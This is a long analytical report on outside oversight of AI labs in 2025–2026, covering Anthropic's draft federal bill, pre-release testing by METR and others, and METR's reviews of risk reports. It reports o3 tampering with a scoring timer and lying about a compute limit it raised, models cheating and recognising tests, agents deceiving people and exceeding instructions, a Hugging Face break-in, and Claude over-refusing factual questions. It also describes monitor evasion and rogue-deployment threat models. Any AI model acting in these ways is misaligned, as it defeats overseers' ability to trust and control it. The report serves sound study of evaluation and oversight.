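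An AI company's safety policy makes no promise to any particular person outside the company, whereas OpenAI's former employees had promises about their equity in letters addressed to them. Critics of the revisions could publish comparisons and ask for the old wording back, as the Future of Life Institute's experts did in July 2026, but the companies lost little by refusing. Regulation would be harder to undo, so what Anthropic would ask legislators for became the most important question.

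### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic supported state laws, endorsing SB 53 before it passed and backing the New York and Illinois laws. Its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for stronger federal rules and opposed letting a federal law override state laws (preemption) unless the federal law was "at least as strong" as Anthropic's own proposals.

On 16 October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to congressional offices. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would have overridden state rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and the reporting of critical incidents. It would have prevented states from requiring independent evaluations, a requirement Illinois had just adopted.

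The draft would have replaced the state rules with a national system of evaluators registered with the US Commerce Department. AI companies could pay the evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge to block the model, but only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Wiblin noted that any order would expire after 45 days and the department would have to prove its whole case again to renew it.

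Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's version was much weaker and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more positive, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and preferring its provisions on evaluators' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act. But he objected that the government would not license the evaluators, as thezvi reports in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Gujarat's polluting plants had bought their audits in a market like this, even though the state certified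 its auditors.

Anthropic had some reason to fear a government with wide powers to halt models. According to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Washington had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Wiblin accepted this concern but thought it was a reason to leave more power with the states. For instance, he suggested also letting state attorneys general take a case to the federal court.

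Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any bill that did not limit state or federal regulation. He said the damage thresholds came from California law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that by 20 October Anthropic had promised to rewrite the preemption clause. Cimino said the new text would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Wiblin objected that this still would not let a state itself halt a model.

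In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom dated 15 October, the day before the leak, Anthropic asked California for something quite different. It proposed that AI companies pay into a state-run fund instead of paying evaluators directly. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026) reports that the state would rate the evaluators and could assign them to companies at random or in rotation. This is close to the system that worked in Gujarat. Under the proposal, the state's attorney general could also ask a court to suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Critics thought the federal draft was meant to take that power away from the states, although a drafting error left its effect unclear.

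The letter shows that Anthropic already knew of a better way to pay evaluators, so the critics did not have to persuade it that one existed. They probably did prompt the company's promise to rewrite the preemption clause, which came within four days of the leak and matched one of their main complaints. Revising a discussion draft was also a much smaller concession than promising to pause would have been. On 30 November, Amodei went further and called for federal rules to set a minimum that states could exceed. By then the Democrats, most of whom had resisted preemption, had won both houses of Congress, which made a bill overriding state laws much harder to pass.

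## Outside testing before release, 2023 to 2025

In both its draft bill and its letter to California, Anthropic assumed that evaluators could find a dangerous ability in time for someone to act on it, though the two documents differed on who should pay the evaluators. Evaluators had been trying to do this since early 2023, on terms that the companies set. Their access improved over the next three years, and they found some worrying behaviour, but there is little evidence that their work changed any release.

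### The terms of a test

While training a model, a company saves versions of it called checkpoints. An outside evaluator usually gets one or more of these, and sometimes the launch candidate, which is the version the company expects to release. Testing an early checkpoint leaves time to act on the results, but the checkpoint may be weaker than the finished model. The launch candidate is closer to what the public will use, but evaluators get it when the company is almost ready to announce it.

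Companies train most models to refuse dangerous requests, so an evaluator who asks an ordinary model about biological weapons may learn only that it refuses. To find out what an attacker could get from the model, the evaluator needs a "helpful-only" version, which answers everything, or at least one without the usual filters. For GPT-5, OpenAI let evaluators of hacking and biological risks test with and without safeguards, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company also let several groups read the model's hidden reasoning, which can show whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, known as sandbagging.

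To get this access, evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, they also need the company's written approval before they publish anything. Confidential information includes the output of any model version that OpenAI has not released. Read literally, that would cover findings from an early checkpoint even after the finished model is released. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and accuracy.

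OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. But evaluators, like Gujarat's auditors, still depend on the companies they assess to invite them back.

### GPT-4 and the role people assumed METR had

In early 2023, the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for signs that they could gather resources, copy themselves or become hard to shut down. The team, which later became METR, announced the work on 17 March in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023).

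OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4 but did not let it fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task). The team also never tested the released version, which could handle longer texts. OpenAI admitted in GPT-4's system card, the safety document published with the model, that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and testing the released version.

Many people still assumed that the companies now had independent oversight. ARC Evals encouraged this a little by describing itself on its website as a partner of Anthropic and OpenAI and suggesting that it might one day certify companies as safe. METR later stated that it had not audited either model and had never meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. It called the tests informal pilots or research collaborations. It had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed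 that its findings would affect the decision to release. The only known result at OpenAI was a passage in the system card.

### Why companies shared so little

Anthropic had expected its part of the work to be simple, but according to its *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), it needed to provide full-time scientific and engineering help, which took resources away from its own testing. After reading ARC's final report, Anthropic's staff also realised that they could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if they had known how the tests worked. ARC had withheld some details, as auditors usually do to stop a client from preparing for the test. But getting the best performance out of a model is difficult, and most of the people who were good at it worked for AI companies.

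Stein-Perlman (May 2024) complained in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that METR seemed to have had no special access for about a year. He argued that "red teamers", outside experts who might each spend ten hours trying to make a model misbehave, were no substitute for evaluators, who may spend thousands of hours building their tests. Governments had little more success in getting access. In November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced that leading companies would work with governments to test models before release. But according to the Center for AI Safety's summary of a *Politico* report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK institute early access, and only Google DeepMind had.

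The article had understated Google's outside testing. Stein-Perlman corrected it after a reader pointed out that outside groups had tested Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks before its release, with the option of turning off its safety filters. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had told *Politico* that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". In the comments on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone who appeared to know METR's work with Anthropic at first hand blamed ordinary disruption, saying that Anthropic had been rebuilding the systems that ran its models and that both organisations kept changing their points of contact. Another commenter recalled an employee at one of the companies saying that outside evaluators were very slow and that the companies were far better at finding out what their own models could do.

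Giving outside testers access took engineering work, but much of that work comes from setting up access for the first time. It explains the trouble in 2023 better than it explains why so little had changed a year later.

### Fifteen days with o3

By April 2025, OpenAI was sharing much more with outside testers. Before releasing its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, it gave early versions to METR, Apollo Research, the security firm Pattern Labs, and the US and British government institutes. METR's work lasted 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card for the models, and OpenAI also gave METR some internal test results.

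Days before the release, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut testing time. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper's eight sources said that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to assess new models. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some dangerous abilities only after two months. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

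METR wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software for running the model as an agent, so more effort would probably have produced higher scores. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models* quotes the passage. Some coverage suggested that METR had less time than it had for OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o1, but according to a correction reproduced in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR had not meant this. METR's remarks are good evidence that the test was short, but they don't show that its own access was shrinking.

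In a short test, METR caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one task, to make a piece of code run faster, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by changing the timer to record an implausibly short time. Apollo gave the model 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500, then lied about it when questioned. Neither group thought o3 was likely to cause a catastrophe, but METR could not rule out sandbagging, because the evidence might appear only in the model's hidden reasoning.

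OpenAI released the models and summarised these findings in the system card. The complaint seems to have had more effect on the next test. For GPT-5, released that August, METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading (METR's *Progress Report*, 2025). Four months earlier, METR had said that much the same things were missing. OpenAI may have had its own reason to agree, since a more thorough outside test makes a more convincing case for release.

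### The gpt-oss review

Also in August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI could not withdraw it afterwards, and a malicious user could train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers therefore trained copies of the model to comply with harmful requests and to get better at biology or hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes this work, which tested whether either copy would reach "High", the level of ability at which OpenAI's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards.

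Few outsiders could afford to repeat this experiment, so OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They read a draft of the paper, details of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers.

According to METR (2025), OpenAI limited recommendations to additional tests and better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities. Recommendations also had to bear on catastrophic risk and be achievable within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had invited suggestions about safeguards as well. METR was not asked whether OpenAI should release the model.

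Much of the review concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten human experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a model's score on that test could determine whether OpenAI classed the model as High.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The table lists these six, followed by three urgent recommendations that OpenAI refused. Those three are not among the six METR marked as urgent, so they presumably came from the other reviewers.

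| Recommendation | Result | What OpenAI did, or why it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA results are reliable | Adopted | Fixed faults that had inflated scores and retested all the models |
| Train the biology copy on data more like ProtocolQA | Adopted | Added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Show how scores rise when the model gets more computing time or attempts | Adopted | Published plots, though METR found them for only one test |
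| State what money, skill and data a poorly resourced attacker would have | Adopted | Defined this in the paper |
| Separate refusals from inability | Adopted | Published results for a copy trained only not to refuse |
| Give clear criteria for High, and justify using ProtocolQA | Partly adopted | Explained the use of ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |
| In every test, let the model make several attempts and keep the best | Refused | Had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from more |
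| Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria | Refused | It measured something that no other test did |
| Measure how far the model could fill in answers that closed models refuse to give | Refused | Closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions, so the result would reveal little |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations in total and that OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to eight. According to METR's breakdown, OpenAI adopted five of seven recommendations on drawing out the model's abilities but only two of six on additional tests. It did not adopt METR's one recommendation about safeguards, which METR had marked as low priority.

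The missing criteria were a serious gap because, without them, outsiders could not check the conclusion of OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group that neither copy had reached High. METR reports that when it raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance. OpenAI did not reveal the thresholds or the reasoning behind them.

METR published its account on 23 October, eleven weeks after the release and with OpenAI's approval. OpenAI had asked METR to remove one passage comparing the published paper with the earlier draft, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The passage was about the criteria for High, the subject of the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had not fully met. METR disclosed the edit and said that its conclusions had not changed. Readers therefore know that the draft contained something relevant to the most important disagreement,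 but they cannot tell what it was.

This is still the best-documented influence that an outside evaluator had on a company's testing in this period. The recommendations were written down before OpenAI acted, the changes matched them closely, and OpenAI credited the reviewers. OpenAI might have found the faults in ProtocolQA without help, but it is less likely to have made all of these changes on its own within a few weeks. The changes gave OpenAI a better estimate of the danger, and it released the model as planned.

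### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each company relaxed some of its filters for the other. The models were already on sale, so the tests could affect only later versions. The companies published the results on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used an AI agent to hold thousands of simulated conversations with models from both companies. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack. OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and all of them sometimes encouraged users who seemed delusional.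 OpenAI (2025) tested Claude models and found that they followed developers' instructions well but were easier than o3 to trick into breaking their safety rules. The Claude models also refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy.

Anthropic ran into some of the same problems as smaller evaluators. It could not use tests that depended on the models' private reasoning. It had also built its software for Claude, which is probably why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of conversations. That a rival with hundreds of specialists had these problems lends some support to the companies' argument that outsiders can underestimate a model.

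Both companies reported improvements afterwards, but neither credited them to the exercise. Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.1 was significantly better at resisting misuse and moderately better on sycophancy, and that it had changed its models' standing instructions to reduce sycophancy further. OpenAI reported similar progress in GPT-5 and said Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing priorities. GPT-5 came out about a month after the tests ended, too soon for the tests to have shaped much of its training.

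Joint testing between Anthropic and OpenAI has not become routine. Bowman and colleagues expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it took so much organising. Soon after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

### What the tests changed

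None of these tests is known to have delayed or stopped a release. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that outside assessments had shaped its release decisions, but the examples it gave were of additional evidence and better methods. The GPT-4 and o3 tests mainly led to added passages in system cards, and the gpt-oss review changed OpenAI's own testing. There is stronger evidence that government testers changed safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had fixed weaknesses found by the US and British institutes. Testing may have had more effect than the public record shows, since a company can quietly fix a fault that an evaluator is not free to disclose.

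Outside testers' access can also shrink. Google DeepMind was ahead of its rivals in working with the UK institute in 2024, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without giving the institute early access, as *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* reports. Sixty UK lawmakers wanted Google to name the outside testers of each model and say exactly when they had tested it (Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust over delayed Gemini* (2025)).

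In September 2025, Hersey wrote in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that no rulebook required developers to share their models for evaluation. By late 2026, this was only partly true because of the EU's code of practice and the Illinois audit law. Elsewhere, private and government evaluators still depend largely on the companies' agreement. Some private evaluators now review companies' written risk claims or work inside the companies with employee-like access.

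One reason for that move is that staff may use a model widely before outsiders finish testing it, as OpenAI has acknowledged. A model that can hack or deceive could do damage inside the company in the meantime.

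## METR's reviews of companies' risk reports

In 2025, Anthropic and METR tried a broader check than testing a model. Anthropic argued in a risk report that the danger from its models was acceptable, and METR judged whether the argument was sound. Testing shows how a model behaves on the tester's tasks, but not whether the company would notice if a model sabotaged its research, which also depends on how the company trains, monitors and secures its models.

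METR had published five reviews of risk reports by November 2026. All five concern the same company, and they repeatedly describe the same weaknesses, so they are the best available record of whether a company acts on an evaluator's advice.

### How a review works

Anthropic makes claims in a risk report, for example that its models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. It gives METR the unredacted report, usually with some other internal material. METR's staff ask questions and send back a list of disagreements, and Anthropic can revise the report before METR publishes its review. In the first three reviews, METR rated the evidence and the reasoning behind each major claim separately from whether it agreed with the claim, so it could accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it.

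METR also comments on what Anthropic has removed from the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists four criteria for judging redactions:

- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the company's stated reasons.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
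- **Materiality:** whether any removed passage bears on METR's disagreements with the report.

Whether a redaction is material probably matters most to outside readers, because a company can have a good reason to remove a passage its whole argument depends on. METR can't publish the passage, but it can warn readers that the public version is missing something important.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | What METR saw | Verdict |
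|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Agreed |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
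| May 2026 | Risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Internal review, survey questions, some monitoring results | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings is low | Internal version of the report only | Best guess was to agree, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated research is low, and its models have not reached the warning threshold | Internal version of the report, extensive company data, about 15 interviews | Agreed on the risk, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold |

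### A mistake in Anthropic's answers

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for requirements that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. They considered nine ways a model could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as hiding flaws in code or corrupting the data used to train its successors.

METR started its review in August 2025 by sending Anthropic a checklist of assumptions for the company to confirm. Several concerned monitorability, meaning how well humans can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. Anthropic answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure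 might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It later published information on the problem when it released another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

A follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to discover that it had given a wrong or at least overconfident answer about its own training. This is the clearest effect of any of the reviews. Testing the finished model would probably not have revealed the problem.

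METR also looked for ways to catch false answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the completed checklist, and it arranged private interviews with staff who had not yet seen the company's answers. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched those answers. One interview is a weak check, but the method could become a strong one because it draws on what staff know without asking anyone to leak. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report, and Anthropic said it had received no reports that it was breaking its safety policy on sabotage.

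METR raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier draft of its review, and 3 significant and 9 minor ones in the published version. Some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. METR still thought Anthropic had underestimated evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that can do this might behave well only during tests. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion anyway, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

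METR judged the redactions reasonable, since they covered information, such as training methods, that could help competitors. But it asked Anthropic to summarise what had been removed about the differences between its models, and Anthropic added some of this to the public version.

### When the conclusion was sounder than the evidence

By March 2026, METR had more reason to worry about evaluation awareness. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* describes 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, though METR did not detect cheating in exactly the same way for both models. Anthropic's case relied heavily on artificial scenarios that the model might recognise as tests. METR thought Anthropic might have missed other misbehaviour.

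METR asked Anthropic to investigate evaluation awareness properly. It also suggested monitoring nearly all use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead of 10%. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

The May review concerned a different danger. If AI systems could do most AI research themselves, their abilities might grow faster than anyone could make them safe. Anthropic had argued in February that Opus 4.6 was not close to doing most AI research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the key question, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software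 around it.

METR obtained the survey questions. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. The survey included a statement that it would help to rule the danger in or out, and a heading that mentioned abilities that "we don't expect to see".

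Five of the 16 had first answered that the model probably could replace a researcher within three months, or already could. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers and then counted all of them as saying no, though one had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It pointed out that staff may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey, and Anthropic had followed up only on answers that implied a high risk.

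METR also thought Anthropic had asked too easy a question, because AI could speed up research enormously without fully replacing researchers, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR wrote that it "would likely disagree" that the risk was very low based on the original report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because, even after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating an important field of research.

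Relying on months of public use was a sensible way to judge Opus 4.6 in May, but that evidence doesn't exist when a company is deciding whether to release a model, or when only its staff use the model. Anthropic had such an internal model by August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff "heavily used" Model 2, which was more capable than Anthropic's best released model. Reviewers of such a model have to rely on the company's evidence and on whatever tests the company lets them run.

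### Two less comfortable verdicts

Anthropic published its next risk report, which ran to 186 pages, in August 2026. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during tests. It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", though the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found "noticeably less conviction".

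Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the first of these claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training gave them much less reassurance. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the assessment would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

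A model's inability to carry out a complicated plan in secret is a fragile reason for calling a risk low, because the next model may be able to do it. Good monitoring is a sturdier reason, since the company can use it on the next model too. METR had also relied partly on limited ability in October 2025. A year later, Anthropic's models were far more capable, but its safeguards were still not the main source of reassurance.

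METR had much better access for the November review. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined internal benchmark scores, data on computing power and surveys of Anthropic's teams. Anthropic had said that faster research might start to become dangerous once AI doubled the pace of progress. In August, it said that its models had not reached this threshold, but that it was less sure of this than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

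METR published a longer assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research at the same time. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Access to Anthropic's data therefore seems to have made the evaluators more worried.

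METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but let METR publish its overall conclusions and state where they depended on missing material. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. This is a serious reason, since a rival would want to know how Anthropic had sped up its research. But METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal (statement reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

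In March, METR said that the redacted material had little influence on its conclusions. By November, METR had learned more about the company, but much of its argument was in the redacted material, so readers were less able to check METR's conclusions.

### What Anthropic did with the advice

The table tracks METR's main requests through Anthropic's later reports. The February 2026 report came out before METR had finished its March review, so the August report was the first real chance to see whether Anthropic had followed METR's advice from March and May.

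| What METR wanted | When it asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Less training pressure on models' written reasoning | October 2025 | Anthropic proposed steps for future models, but disclosed more such pressure in August 2026 |
| Evidence that monitoring works | October 2025 and March 2026 | The August report included evaluations of automated monitoring, but METR still had doubts in October |
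| Research on whether models recognise tests | October 2025 and March 2026 | It was METR's main objection in March, and Anthropic listed it as a limitation in August |
| Harder tests to show what models can't do | October 2025 and March 2026 | In spring 2026, Anthropic still relied on the survey of 16 staff |
| A corrected account of the survey | Spring 2026 | METR expected Anthropic to make the correction |
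| Attention to faster research, short of full automation | May 2026 | The August report used a threshold based on the pace of progress |
| An end to Anthropic's general right to veto reviews | March and May 2026 | Anthropic kept the veto for the October review but had only redaction rights in November |

Anthropic corrected its arguments faster than it improved its evidence. It revised its Opus 4.6 report within about a week of METR's comments, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Anthropic could settle most of these by explaining a claim better or narrowing it, but measuring how often a model detects that it is being tested takes new experiments. METR published reviews of both the original and the revised text in March and again in May, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic had answered. If readers had seen only the final version, they would have judged Anthropic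 by a better report than it originally wrote, and METR would have seemed to have little effect.

The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes evaluations of the company's monitoring and a section on evaluation awareness, both of which METR had asked about. METR can't be given sole credit, because Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team was also reviewing drafts of the sabotage reports and may have raised the same points. Anthropic was already watching for signs of faster research before METR objected in May, so it may have had its own reasons for basing its threshold on the pace of progress.

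Advice on training seems to have had the least lasting effect. METR found Anthropic's proposals promising in 2025, but *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August 2026 report, has a section headed "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot", though Anthropic had disclosed the problem. The first report also said its conclusion would need another look if another major AI developer began using Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic dropped this useful condition from its argument in early 2026, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it.

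The change to the veto most closely matches what METR asked for. METR had written twice that companies should be able to remove sensitive information but not block a review, and Anthropic agreed to this in a wider access deal in October 2026. The reviews themselves are less secure because, as thezvi points out, Anthropic's 2026 safety policy promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive outside review. Anthropic's next risk report should appear by mid-February 2027 and will show whether it has acted on the criticisms of October and November.

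### Four companies in one report

METR wanted to examine other companies in the same way. In November 2025, it planned regular assessments of whole companies, which it would combine into public reports on the industry (METR, 2025). Each assessment would cover whatever the company was running at the time, including unreleased models.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a trial covering the month from 16 February 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving. METR also drew on incidents the companies had privately reported to it, and on their statements that they had not intentionally trained models'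 reasoning to look legible. Separately, METR has stress-tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, and METR's *Updates* reports that METR found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity:

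- **Means:** agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth.
- **Motive:** on hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity:** company monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher managed to fool or disable some monitors, though METR thought this would be very hard for current models.

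METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months. It published the report in May, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments. But they kept three other kinds of control:

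- A company could leave without any public notice until it had approved the use of its unpublished information.
- It could redact that information or have METR present it anonymously.
- METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

### What METR held back

Critics of this kind of arrangement argue that an evaluator that needs future access will soften its findings. One reader of METR's announcement said, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

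METR itself supplied much of the evidence for this criticism. It wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the trial and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark each removal.

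METR replied that it still stood by its claims and conclusions. It called the trial an excellent step towards outside assessment that others could repeat, and said future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

The reviews of Anthropic give METR's reply some support. METR publicly called the company's evidence inadequate in May 2026, and three months later Anthropic gave it more access than it had before. Anthropic also could have vetoed the harsh review in October but didn't. However, Anthropic has built its reputation on safety, and blocking a critical review would have been embarrassing. A company whose reputation depends less on safety might stop answering METR's messages. The published reviews also leave out any criticism METR decided not to make, so they may make METR look more independent than it is.

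METR depends on AI companies mostly for access. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, so it is unlikely to close if a company declines to invite it back. But donors can't give it access to unreleased models.

Leaving out a weak and irrelevant criticism does little harm, and any careful evaluator would do the same. Avoiding comparisons does more harm. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii improved their face-analysis software within months of an audit that let customers compare their error rates. METR reported that the quality of monitoring varied but gave readers little help in working out which company's was worst, so no company had to fear losing customers or recruits over it.

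Companies' ability to withdraw without the public knowing is a bigger problem for anyone trying to judge the industry, because a company with something to hide has the strongest reason to leave. The four companies in the report all stayed, but if a fifth had joined and then withdrawn, the public report could have looked the same. METR could fix much of this by naming the participants at the start of its next assessment, before any of them knows the results.

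## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack

Hugging Face announced the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not keep the attack secret. By contrast, OpenAI could have left METR's four-company trial without the public finding out.

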